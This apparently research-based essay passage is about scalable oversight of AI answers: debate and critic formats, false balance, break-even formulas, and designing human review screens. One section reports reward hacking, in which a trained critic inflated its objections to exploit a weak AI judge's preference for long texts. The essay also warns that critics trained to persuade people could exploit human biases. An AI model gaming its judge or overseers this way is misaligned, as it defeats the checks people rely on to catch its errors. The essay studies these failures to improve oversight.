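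Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and that statement agreed with judges who saw the full debate on 94% to 99% of verdicts. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round of debate and three. The evidence from human judges is more limited. In Parrish and colleagues' study, reading counter-arguments didn't help judges, but neither did reading the opening arguments. If a single objection is enough for people too, they would have much less to read.

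The new format explains at most part of the better results in May. The February experiments also included a version with one proposer and a critic, in which participants could already choose their positions. That version beat consultancy in only one of eight comparisons. On the grid puzzles with GPT-5 models, its verdicts were right 72.6% of the time, against 78.0% for consultancy. When the debaters wrote four drafts of each speech and used the best, debate was right 80.1% of the time, against 75.0% for consultancy. The May experiments used stronger models, harder tasks and a different score. Judging one answer at a time avoids the problem of two wrong solutions, but the stronger critics and judges probably explain much of the improvement.

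A human overseer would have to meet the same two conditions. The useful objections pointed to something specific, such as an input that makes a program fail or an example grid that breaks the proposed rule. Someone who can't program could check the grid but might not be able to check the program. People take sincere human dissenters more seriously than those told to object, and they might also take an AI critic more seriously if it was free to agree, but these experiments did not test that.

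### Debaters that can change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, let the debaters concede. They collected 620 cases in which two different models disagreed about an expert-level question and one of them was right. In one condition, each model had to defend its first answer for five turns. In the other, the models looked for the point their disagreement depended on, and either could adopt the other's answer. Weak AI judges were right 49.2% of the time after the fixed debates and 62.1% after the open discussions. The fixed debates were also worse than no exchange, since the judges were right 57.0% of the time when they read separate arguments from the two models.

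However, the judges contributed very little to the 62.1%. The models ended up agreeing in at least 96% of cases, and the judge almost always accepted the answer they agreed on. On average, the better model in each pair had been right 64.6% of the time before any discussion, so a judge that always followed that model's initial answers would have been slightly more accurate. Jiang and colleagues also found that debate worked better than open discussion for stronger judges, so it is hard to guess which would suit people.

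Sometimes the model with the right answer gave it up, so both models ended up supporting the wrong one. Jiang and colleagues call this an *agreement trap*. An overseer who sees only the final agreement would have no sign that the models had disagreed. Showing her the original disagreement would at least let her know which questions to check more closely.

### What training rewards

A model may stop following instructions to be fair if training rewards something else. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to be both proposer and critic on math problems, with a weaker AI as judge. They instructed the critic either to confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest evidence against every solution. Under both sets of instructions, the critic got a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution, so confirming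 a correct solution lowered its reward.

In early runs, the critic's objections grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favored long texts. Limiting objections to 150 words or fewer prevented this. With a limit, the proposer's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when it trained without a critic, and the judge remained better at recognizing wrong answers.

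Training a model to win can therefore be useful if it has an opponent. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that AI judges became more accurate when debaters had trained to win, but not when consultants had trained to persuade them unopposed. People may not share an AI judge's preference for long objections, but they have other biases. Training a critic to persuade human judges would also reward it for exploiting those biases.

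## False balance: when two equal-looking cases lower accuracy

*False balance* means presenting two unequal cases so that they look about equally strong. It can mislead readers even if every sentence is true. The standard example is a news program that gives a climate scientist and a climate-change denier the same amount of time. An AI that always writes equally long paragraphs for and against a claim risks creating false balance whenever the evidence is lopsided.

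*The Epistemic Dangers of Journalistic Balance* argues that an audience may be reasonable to conclude from such a program that the question is unsettled. Most listeners can't assess climate science themselves, and a respected broadcaster doesn't normally stage a debate about something experts have settled. This inference doesn't work for AI output, because the model writes a case against every answer, but readers may still make the inference out of habit.

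### Opposing experts next to the numbers

In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether two opposing comments mislead people who can also see exactly how many experts take each side. In three versions of one experiment, almost 800 Americans estimated the scores that a review website had given ten unnamed films. Critics had largely agreed that five were good and had given the other five mixed reviews. All the participants saw how many reviews of each film were positive, mixed and negative. Some also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, and knew how Koehler had chosen them.

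The excerpts made people worse at separating the good films from the mediocre ones. The effect was small in two versions (0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations) and larger (0.59) in the third, where people rated each excerpt before judging the film. In that version, people who saw only the counts gave the good films an average of 88.9 out of 100 and the mediocre ones 53.8. With the opposing excerpts, the averages were 84.0 and 53.5, so nearly all of the change was in the good films, which critics agreed about. The estimates were significantly further from the real scores in only one of the three versions.

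Koehler then recruited 402 people for an experiment that used real answers from a panel of leading economists. Each person saw one of four statements and the percentages of economists who agreed with it, were uncertain or disagreed.

| Statement | Agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
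| Automation is a central reason for stagnant American wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

About half the participants also read a short comment from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed. The comments hardly affected how much agreement people perceived on automation and the minimum wage, where the economists were divided. But they lowered perceived agreement on the carbon tax and taxi fares (p = 0.001 for the difference between the two kinds of issue). Participants who read the comments were also less likely to think that economists agreed enough on those two issues to guide government policy.

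People also estimated how likely two randomly chosen economists were to share an opinion. For the carbon tax, the percentages imply a likelihood of about 87%, but the comments distorted these estimates too. Showing the percentages after the comments instead of before them made no significant difference. A screen that shows an AI is right 93% of the time, next to two paragraphs of equal length, might distort people's judgments in a similar way.

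Koehler suggests several explanations. People may give too much weight to a comment even when they know it was chosen because it disagrees with the majority. In an earlier experiment, people who watched an interview with a cruel prison guard drew conclusions about prison guards in general, although they knew the interviewers had picked him for his cruelty. Two opposing comments may also make people see the question as having two sides, which pulls their estimates toward the middle. Or the conflict may make them feel less certain about everything.

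Nemeth's participants, by contrast, seemed to discount objections from an assigned devil's advocate. The results may differ because Koehler's experts believed what they wrote, and only the choice of whom to quote was artificial. When an AI writes an objection on request, both the objection and the decision to include it are artificial, so readers might give it too much weight or too little.

### Saying where the evidence lies

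The usual remedy in journalism is to state which side most experts or most of the evidence supports, which is called a *weight-of-evidence statement*. *When Fairness is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2021) tested this remedy in three experiments on climate change. Participants read contrarian views, such as the claim that climate change is not a problem, either alone or alongside a climate scientist's view. In both cases, they then underestimated how much experts agree, whether or not the contrarian had relevant expertise.

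When people then read a statement about the broad consensus among experts, their belief in climate change and their estimates of expert agreement did not fall, and some rose. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* similarly reports that falsely balanced coverage lowered people's estimates of how much climate scientists agree, and that a message about the consensus canceled the effect.

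These results don't necessarily conflict with Koehler's, in which exact numbers did not prevent the distortion, because the experiments made different comparisons. All of Koehler's participants saw the numbers, so Koehler's experiments show that opposing comments do some harm even with numbers, but not how much more harm they would do without them. A statement about the evidence can undo most of the harm and still leave readers slightly less accurate than if they had read only the statement. Wording and timing may matter too. A statement that experts agree is harder to overlook than a row of percentages.

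Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) tested two other remedies in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, one of which was to outnumber the denier. In three experiments, 887 people, nearly all German students, watched a mock television discussion about vaccination against an invented disease. The panel had either three science advocates and three deniers or five advocates and one denier. Outnumbering the denier did not reliably protect viewers' attitudes, even when all the guests spoke. This is discouraging for designers who hope to convey the strength of each side by showing five models that agree and one that dissents.

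A short text explaining false balance before the discussion helped a little, even though it did not indicate whether this particular discussion was unbalanced. The warning accounted for at most about 4% of the variation in how far people's views moved, and it had no significant effect on general attitudes in the last experiment. A direct rebuttal from a science advocate accounted for between 4% and 15%. As in the debate experiments, answering the misleading argument seems to help.

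A weight-of-evidence statement is harder to write for an AI's answer. A journalist can find out what climate scientists think, but an overseer is checking the answer because nobody has told her whether it is right. If the statement comes from the same model that wrote the two cases, it is another recommendation from that model and will be wrong whenever the model is. A record of how often the model has been right on similar questions would be better evidence, because someone else can check it. But it doesn't show whether this particular answer is right, and an overseer who sees a high figure may stop reading the two cases.

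### How often the AI has to be wrong

A case against the AI's answer tends to help when the answer is wrong and hurt when it is right. Whether it raises accuracy overall therefore depends on how often the AI is right. Let G be the gain in the overseer's accuracy on wrong answers when she reads a two-sided text instead of a one-sided one, L her loss of accuracy on right answers, and p the share of the AI's answers that are right. Her overall accuracy changes by

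(1 − p)G − pL.

The two-sided text wins when (1 − p)G is greater than pL, and the formats do equally well at

p = G / (G + L).

If G and L are equal, the break-even point is 50%. If the gain is twice the loss, it is 67%. Above the break-even point, there are too few wrong answers for the gain to make up for the loss.

The table applies this formula to the exam problems that Palod and colleagues used, the claims that Si and colleagues had people check, and the COVID-19 experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. The COVID-19 row compares debate with a single consultant who defended either the wrong answer or the right one. Debate always includes both answers, so its accuracy is 70.1% in both columns.

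| Experiment | Accuracy when the AI is wrong, one-sided → two-sided | Accuracy when the AI is right, one-sided → two-sided | G | L | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 35% → 56% | 87% → 73% | 0.21 | 0.14 | 60% |
| Exam problems | 42.0% → 53.1% | 74.0% → 67.7% | 0.111 | 0.063 | 64% |
| COVID-19 claims | 37.4% → 70.1% | 83.9% → 70.1% | 0.327 | 0.138 | 70% |

These break-even points are calculated from published averages, not observed, but they help explain why the experiments reached different conclusions. In the fact-checking study, ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, well above the break-even point, and people who saw both cases did worse overall. In the exam study, the AI was right half the time, and people who saw both cases did slightly better. For Le and colleagues' house prices, the same calculation gave a break-even point of about 76%, and the model was also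 wrong about half the time.

For COVID-19 claims, the break-even point was about 74% for judges with mainstream views and 63% for skeptics, who were misled less often by a wrong consultant. Both figures may be too high, because the debate judges had more practice. If the extra practice accounts for five percentage points of their accuracy, the overall break-even point falls from 70% to about 60%.

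Whether two-sided text helps also depends on what it is compared with. In the fact-checking study, people who saw both cases were more accurate than people who saw only the claim, whether ChatGPT was right (73% against 61%) or wrong (56% against 49%). The exam study shows the same pattern when two-sided text is compared with the bare answer. Taken at face value, two-sided text therefore beats no explanation however accurate the AI is. Compared with reading the ten Wikipedia passages, though, it raised accuracy by only two points when ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by six when ChatGPT was right, so it would help overall only if ChatGPT were right less than 25% of the time.

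Even the more accurate format can leave people less accurate than if they did no checking. At the fact-checking rates, with an AI that is right 90% of the time, people would be right about 82% of the time with one-sided text and 71% with two-sided text, compared with 90% if they accepted every answer.

### When a missed error costs more

Accepting a wrong drug dose may do much more harm than sending a correct one back for a second check. If a missed error costs k times as much as a false alarm, the gain counts k times as much as the loss, and the break-even point becomes

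p = kG / (kG + L).

With k = 10, it rises to about 94% for the fact-checking study, 95% for the exam problems and 96% for the COVID-19 claims. The formula can also show how serious a missed error has to be before the second case is worth having:

k > [p / (1 − p)] × (L / G).

At the fact-checking rates, arguing both sides makes sense only if k is more than 2.4 when the AI is right 78% of the time, about 13 at 95%, and 66 at 99%. So as models become more accurate, arguing both sides of every answer makes sense only when mistakes would be increasingly serious, unless the format also improves.

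However, a high k favors anything that makes people more suspicious, including the invented format X. In the fact-checking study, the second case seems to have done little besides make readers more suspicious. Readers of both cases got 73% of the correctly explained claims right and 56% of the wrongly explained ones. Under the usual signal-detection model, if readers of the one-sided explanation became strict enough to match that 73%, they would get about 55% of the wrongly explained claims right. An overseer could therefore get nearly all of the benefit by reading half as much and rejecting more, if she could make herself do it. For the exam problems, the same adjustment would leave readers of one-sided text accepting about 51% of wrong answers, compared with 47% for readers of both cases, so the second case may have added a little information.

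### How far to trust the calculation

These break-even points are imprecise. Only 16 people saw each format in the fact-checking study. If the errors in G and L are independent, the variation among those people gives a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 85% for the break-even point, which includes ChatGPT's accuracy of 78%. The exam data fit almost any break-even point, because the loss on right answers could easily be due to chance.

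The calculation also assumes that people judge right answers and wrong answers equally well however accurate the AI is, which is probably not exactly true. Someone who sees one error in fifty answers may start to skim both paragraphs, and the remaining errors may be harder to find. If skimming shrinks the gain and the loss by the same proportion, the break-even point doesn't move, because it depends only on their ratio. But if wrong answers become harder to recognize while objections to right answers stay just as distracting, the gain shrinks faster than the loss and the break-even point falls. The formula would then be too favorable to two-sided text for the most accurate models.

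None of the three experiments varied how often the AI was right. Palod and colleagues fixed the AI's accuracy at 50% because with a nearly perfect AI, people who trust every answer are usually right and all formats appear to work. This is a good way to test whether people can spot errors, but it also favors a format that makes them accept fewer answers.

Comparing different studies is a weak test of the formula, since they also differ in their tasks and participants. The results mostly fit, with gains in the exam and house-price studies and a loss in the fact-checking study. Recchia and colleagues' chatbot experiment is an exception. Its AI was right 75% of the time, yet people who also read an argument for each answer were right four percentage points more often, a difference that was not significant. A direct test would give people the same formats with an AI that is right 50%, 75% or 95%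 of the time, and let them see enough answers to notice the difference.

### Justified doubt

Presenting two equally strong cases is false balance only when the evidence favors one side. In Koehler's experiment, the opposing comments did little harm on the minimum wage, where 38% of the economists agreed and 36% disagreed. A reader who saw only one of those comments could easily have formed a less accurate impression. Koehler also cites earlier research on legal cases, in which people who saw both sides' arguments predicted outcomes more accurately than people who saw one side's, even though they felt less confident.

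The same text can make readers more accurate on one question and less accurate on another. In an invented example, a reader who sees only the case for an AI's answer ends up 95% sure of it, and one who sees both cases ends up 60% sure. The table gives their expected Brier scores, where lower is better.

| | Says 95% | Says 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Settled question: such answers are right 95% of the time | 0.05 | 0.17 |
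| Open question: such answers are right 55% of the time | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The second case more than triples her score on the settled question by creating doubt that the evidence doesn't justify, but on the open question it removes unjustified confidence. The two paragraphs may look equally convincing on both questions, so she needs other evidence to know how much doubt is reasonable.

One way to avoid false balance would be to show both cases only for the kinds of question the AI often gets wrong. Si and colleagues suggest something similar: show people the explanation when it is probably right, and the source passages when it is probably wrong. But the right questions can be hard to identify. In their data, ChatGPT's explanations were right 80.4% of the time when the search had found all the necessary evidence and 67.6% of the time when it had not. Missing evidence is a useful warning sign,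 but even 67.6% is above the study's estimated break-even point of 60%. If people's accuracy was similar for both groups of claims, which is doubtful, a second paragraph would have lowered it for both. Showing both cases even for the claims with missing evidence would have been justified only if a missed error was at least about 1.4 times as harmful as a false alarm.

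## Designing the screen an overseer works from

None of the experiments described so far tested a complete review screen, so a designer has to put one together from findings about its parts. The table gives a starting point for each part. "Tested" means people used the feature in a controlled comparison, "inferred" means the advice follows from experiments on something else, and "untested" means nobody seems to have tried it with people.

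| Design choice | Starting point | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to argue both sides | Only where errors are common or very costly | Inferred |
| What triggers the opposing case | Signs that this answer may be wrong | Inferred (tested for a trigger that uses the person's trust) |
| The overseer's own judgment | Record it first if she can form one | Tested, with mixed results |
| Sources | Put the passage beside the argument | Tested for whether people open it, inferred for accuracy |
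| Strength of each side | Show a track record after her first judgment | Untested |
| Small checks with known error rates | Use them where the task allows | Proved mathematically, untested |
| Order and length | Two short cases, shown together | Inferred |
| Second reviewer | Ask for an independent verdict | Inferred |

### Whether to show an opposing case

To apply the break-even formula, a designer needs the AI's track record and an estimate of how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm.

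The track record should come from answers that someone has fully checked, with a separate figure for each kind of question. An AI that is right on 97% of billing questions and 70% of contract questions needs two different screens, and its average accuracy would hide that.

A sample of 50 checked answers may also be too small to settle whether the AI should argue both sides. If 45 of the 50 were right, the AI's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. At the rates in Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, arguing both sides would make sense at 79% accuracy if a missed error were about 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm. At 96%, a missed error would have to be about 15 times as bad.

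### Showing it only some of the time

A screen can also show the opposing case only some of the time. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) based this on how much the person trusted the AI. Participants answered 30 school science questions, each with two options. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. After learning which option was right, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. If the rating was below 5, the AI's next answer came with an argument for it. If it was above 8, the next answer came with an argument against it.

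The version with a real language model used a small Llama model from 2024 and had 30 people in each condition. The first two rows of the table count only cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's.

| | No added arguments | Arguments chosen by trust |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed, at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Right advice rejected, at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Final decisions correct, at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

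This is encouraging because both kinds of mistake became rarer, and a format that only makes people suspicious can't reduce both. But Srinivasan and Thomason give no significance test with these figures. The arguments may also have changed who reported high or low trust, in which case the two columns compare somewhat different people.

Their earlier experiments with a simulated AI support the main idea. Showing counter-arguments when trust was high significantly reduced over-reliance among both ordinary participants and doctors making diagnoses. Showing them on every question helped less. When the AI was overconfident, people with high trust did worse with constant counter-arguments than with none.

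A forced ten-second pause at high trust also reduced over-reliance, so some of the benefit may come from slowing people down. The Llama model attempted each question ten times, and its counter-argument was the reasoning from an attempt that had reached the other answer, not an objection written on request. If all ten attempts agreed, there was no counter-argument, so the presence of one showed readers that the model had reached different answers across its attempts.

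Trust is hard to use as a trigger at work. Participants learned the right answer after every question, which doesn't happen in a real review queue. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate trust from the history of each session, but their best method's estimates correlated only 0.51 with people's ratings and were poor at identifying very high or low trust. A screen could prompt reviewers to rate their trust every twenty answers or so, but nobody has tested that. High trust may also be justified, for example when the AI is right 98% of the time.

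It is probably better to show the opposing case only when there are signs that the answer itself is doubtful, such as disagreement between independent attempts, missing sources or a poor record on that kind of question. But once reviewers learn that doubtful answers come with an objection, they may accept all other answers without reading them, including wrong answers that showed none of these signs.

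### Asking for the overseer's judgment first

*Cognitive forcing* is any step that interrupts a quick, automatic decision and makes the person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, with examples such as checklists and requiring a doctor to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps on 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

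| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped people resist the AI's wrong suggestions, but it barely changed their overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so these figures imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%. Even with forcing, people did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

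The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. People found the forcing designs more complex, but their trust in the AI and their wish to use the system were not significantly lower. The experiment is nonetheless often cited as evidence that people dislike the designs that help them most. Across the whole task, forcing mainly helped people who enjoy mental effort, as Buçinca and colleagues report. But people who enjoy it less gained about as much at finding the right ingredient when the AI's suggestion was wrong (one group went from 8% to 29%, the other from 9% to 26%).

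Later results are mixed. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of clinical imaging, found that participants were at higher risk of anchoring on the AI's findings when they saw them immediately than when they made a provisional diagnosis first. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarizes similar comparisons, in which people who saw the AI's answer first were faster and more confident but over-relied on it more. One comparison found no significant difference in accuracy.

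Answering before seeing advice doesn't guarantee that people will judge independently. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered first, but on the logic questions, people given ordinary advice switched to it 56% of the time when it was wrong and differed from their own answer. People can also make the opposite mistake. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, they rejected most of the correct advice that conflicted with their first judgment.

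Recording a first judgment is therefore most useful when the overseer can quickly form a reasonable one. The reviewer who couldn't solve the integral would only be guessing, and she might then defend her guess. Asking her for a probability instead of a verdict may make it easier for her to change her mind, though this is untested. Her employer can also compare her first and final judgments on answers that someone later checks, to find out whether the AI's arguments tend to move her toward the truth.

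### Putting the source next to the argument

Sources help people more when they read them. In the experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people who were given links to sources opened at least one for only about a quarter of the questions. When they opened a link, they answered correctly 60.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% when they didn't, and took about twice as long (2.11 minutes against 1.08). People chose whether to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference in accuracy. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link still answered correctly only 37.0% of the time.

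Adding an explanation to the links raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, and with right answers from 73.4% to 79.9%. Overall accuracy was 52.6% with links alone and 51.5% with links and an explanation. A designer should therefore consider showing only the links, at least for simple factual questions.

The newer fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* made sources easier to open. Its 208 participants each saw eight claims with an AI's verdict and certainty. Boxes in the same window hid two excerpts from the evidence, and participants could reveal each with one click. They could use the AI's verdict or choose to do more research. About 64% opened both excerpts for every claim, and only three participants never opened any.

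Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong, so they were good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The excerpts may explain this, but every participant had access to them, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them. The difference in clicking also can't be attributed to placement alone, because the tasks and instructions differed too.

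As with the links, people looked at less of the evidence when they had an explanation. Without one, 83% of participants opened all of it, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. But those groups didn't use wrong verdicts significantly more often. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and participants wanted them. Some treated statistics in an excerpt as a sign that it was reliable. A real screen should name the source, because otherwise people may trust a passage just because it contains numbers.

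These results suggest that a screen showing both sides should place the exact source passage beside each argument and clearly mark any argument that has none. The opposing passage matters as much as the supporting one, because physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study often gave up right answers when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one.

Software could also mark contradictions within an argument. In the materials for the experiment with links, 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did. Readers were better at rejecting the contradictory ones. This is a small sample from a 2024 model, and current models probably contradict themselves less often. But marking a real contradiction takes almost none of the reader's time.

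### Saying how strong each side is

A label saying which case is stronger could reduce false balance, but if the same model writes it, it is just another recommendation.

People respond to such labels even when the labels are uninformative. In *Show me the evidence*, participants used the AI's verdict 62.6% of the time when its stated certainty was above 50% and 46.5% when it was below. The researchers had chosen the claims so that certainty was unrelated to whether the verdict was right. Participants couldn't have known this, so following the number was reasonable, but the result shows how much a miscalibrated label can influence people.

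Marking doubtful words instead of rating the whole answer doesn't avoid the problem. Bo and colleagues highlighted words that the model had given a low probability, which may only mean that it could have used a synonym. On the logic questions, people followed wrong advice less often (38% instead of 56%), but they seemed to follow right advice less often too (52% instead of 66%, a drop that was not statistically significant).

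A label based on the AI's track record could read: "We fully checked 400 answers to questions of this kind, and 352 were right. When a second attempt gave a different answer, as it did here, 31 of 50 were right." The screen could show this after the overseer has recorded her first judgment, so that it corrects her impression without replacing it, though this is untested. If the figures are accurate, she will usually do well to follow them.

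### Small checks with known error rates

The designs so far depend on how persuasive the overseer finds an argument. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc propose a method to remove that dependence. A person accepts an AI's claim only after it passes a series of small checks, each with a known chance of exposing a false claim. A persuasive explanation affects the decision only if it leads to a check.

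In the simplest version, the claim must pass n checks of the same kind. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, c the lowest chance that the person performs it correctly, and a the lowest chance that the AI gives an adequate response when its claim is true. Then

chance of accepting a false claim ≤ [1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (ac)ⁿ.

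Each added check makes a false claim less likely to get through, but also gives a true claim another chance to fail. A tired reviewer performs checks less reliably, which increases both kinds of error.

One of Zhang and colleagues' examples is checking a claimed product of two matrices (large tables of numbers). A known shortcut uses random numbers to test the product without recalculating it, and catches a wrong product at least half the time. With q = 0.5, a = 0.99 and c = 0.9915, a person using five such checks would accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91.1% of the time. Multiplying the matrices by hand is exact in principle, but Zhang and colleagues assume that a person would do it correctly only 93.8% of the time. She could then accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time, which misses their 5% target.

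The result depends on the assumed mental load of multiplying by hand. If that load were half as large, the single full check would meet both targets. The method was tested only with language models in both roles. Answers that the checking model accepted without revision were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others.

The method also suits only some tasks. Suppose a conference schedule must meet 50 requirements and breaks exactly one. Each randomly chosen check has a 1 in 50 chance of finding the broken requirement, so even a perfect reviewer would need 149 random checks to bring the risk of accepting the schedule below 5%. Checking all 50 requirements once would be better. Random checks save work when an error affects a large share of the possible checks, as it does with the matrices.

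An AI's objections can still guide the review. Zhang and colleagues let the person choose some checks by following the conversation, as long as she picks a fixed share at random. If half are random and each random check catches a false claim half the time, every round has at least a 25% chance of catching it. If the objections are useless and she makes no mistakes, she would then need 11 checks instead of 5 to reach the 5% target.

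### Order, length, reviewers and time

The order of two cases can affect verdicts, so a screen should show them side by side and randomize which is on the left. Each case should be short and point to a specific step or passage, because AI judges got almost all the benefit of a debate from a critic's first statement.

A second reviewer helps most if she judges independently, because voting can improve accuracy, while discussion added nothing in Carro and colleagues' experiment. In the fact-checking study, people who read both cases accepted 73% of right answers and 44% of wrong ones. If two such reviewers make independent mistakes and an answer needs both approvals, they will accept only 19% of wrong answers, but also only 53% of right ones. Requiring both approvals mainly makes review stricter, and it takes twice the time.

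Extra time doesn't reliably improve accuracy. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, hiding the AI's final answer nearly doubled the relative time people spent on advice about the estimation questions, but didn't make their reliance more appropriate overall. The plain disclaimer, which helped on the logic questions, took hardly any extra time. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A designer can apply the same test to an opposing case. If reading it and checking its objection takes longer than solving the problem, the reviewer should work without it.

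Short delays also add up. A 30-second wait before each of 200 answers would take 100 minutes a day.

### A queue of 200 answers

A hypothetical reviewer receives 200 AI answers a day, 180 right and 20 wrong. The rates and times below are assumptions, except for the acceptance rates, which come from the fact-checking study.

| Assumption | One-sided text | Two-sided text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a right answer | 87% | 73% |
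| Catches a wrong answer | 35% | 56% |
| Reading time per answer | 1 minute | 2 minutes |

Every answer the overseer rejects gets a full check, which takes five minutes and always determines correctly whether the answer is right. An automatic flag, such as disagreement from a second model, marks 40 of the 200 answers. Of these, 12 are wrong and 28 are right. The other 160 answers include 8 errors, so the flag catches 12 of the 20 errors, or 60%.

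| Plan | Errors caught (of 20) | Right answers fully checked (of 180) | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided text for all 200 | 7.0 | 23.4 | 352 minutes |
| Two-sided text for all 200 | 11.2 | 48.6 | 699 minutes |
| Two-sided text for the 40 flagged, one-sided for the rest | 9.5 | 27.3 | 424 minutes |
| Full check of the 40 flagged, one-sided text for the rest | 14.8 | 47.8 | 473 minutes |

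Reviewing every answer with two-sided text would take almost 12 hours, so one person can't do it in a day. Using it only for the flagged answers catches 2.5 more errors than one-sided text alone, and each additional error caught takes 29 extra minutes. Extending it to the remaining answers catches another 1.7 errors, at 164 minutes each. The flag has to be informative for this to work. If it marked 40 answers at random, each additional error caught would take 83 minutes.

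The last row shows a better option than either two-sided plan. If a five-minute check can settle whether an answer is correct, the flagged answers should go directly to that check, without two-sided text. Fully checking the 40 flagged answers and accepting the other 160 unread would catch 12 errors in 200 minutes. Using two-sided text for all 200 answers would catch fewer errors and take 699 minutes.

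But overseers often need arguments because no quick, reliable check exists. The choice then depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a false alarm. By the break-even formula, at the same rates, two-sided text is better for the flagged answers if a missed error is more than about 1.6 times as bad, and for the unflagged answers only if it is more than about 12.7 times as bad. Between those values, arguing both sides of only the flagged answers is the best of the first three plans, before counting reading time.

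The assumed rates could be quite wrong for a different reviewer, especially by the 150th answer of the day. Her employer could measure them by mixing answers already known to be wrong into the queue and randomly assigning each one a format. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 35% versus 56%, the employer would need nearly 90 known errors in each format. It would also need answers known to be right, to measure how many she rejects in each format.
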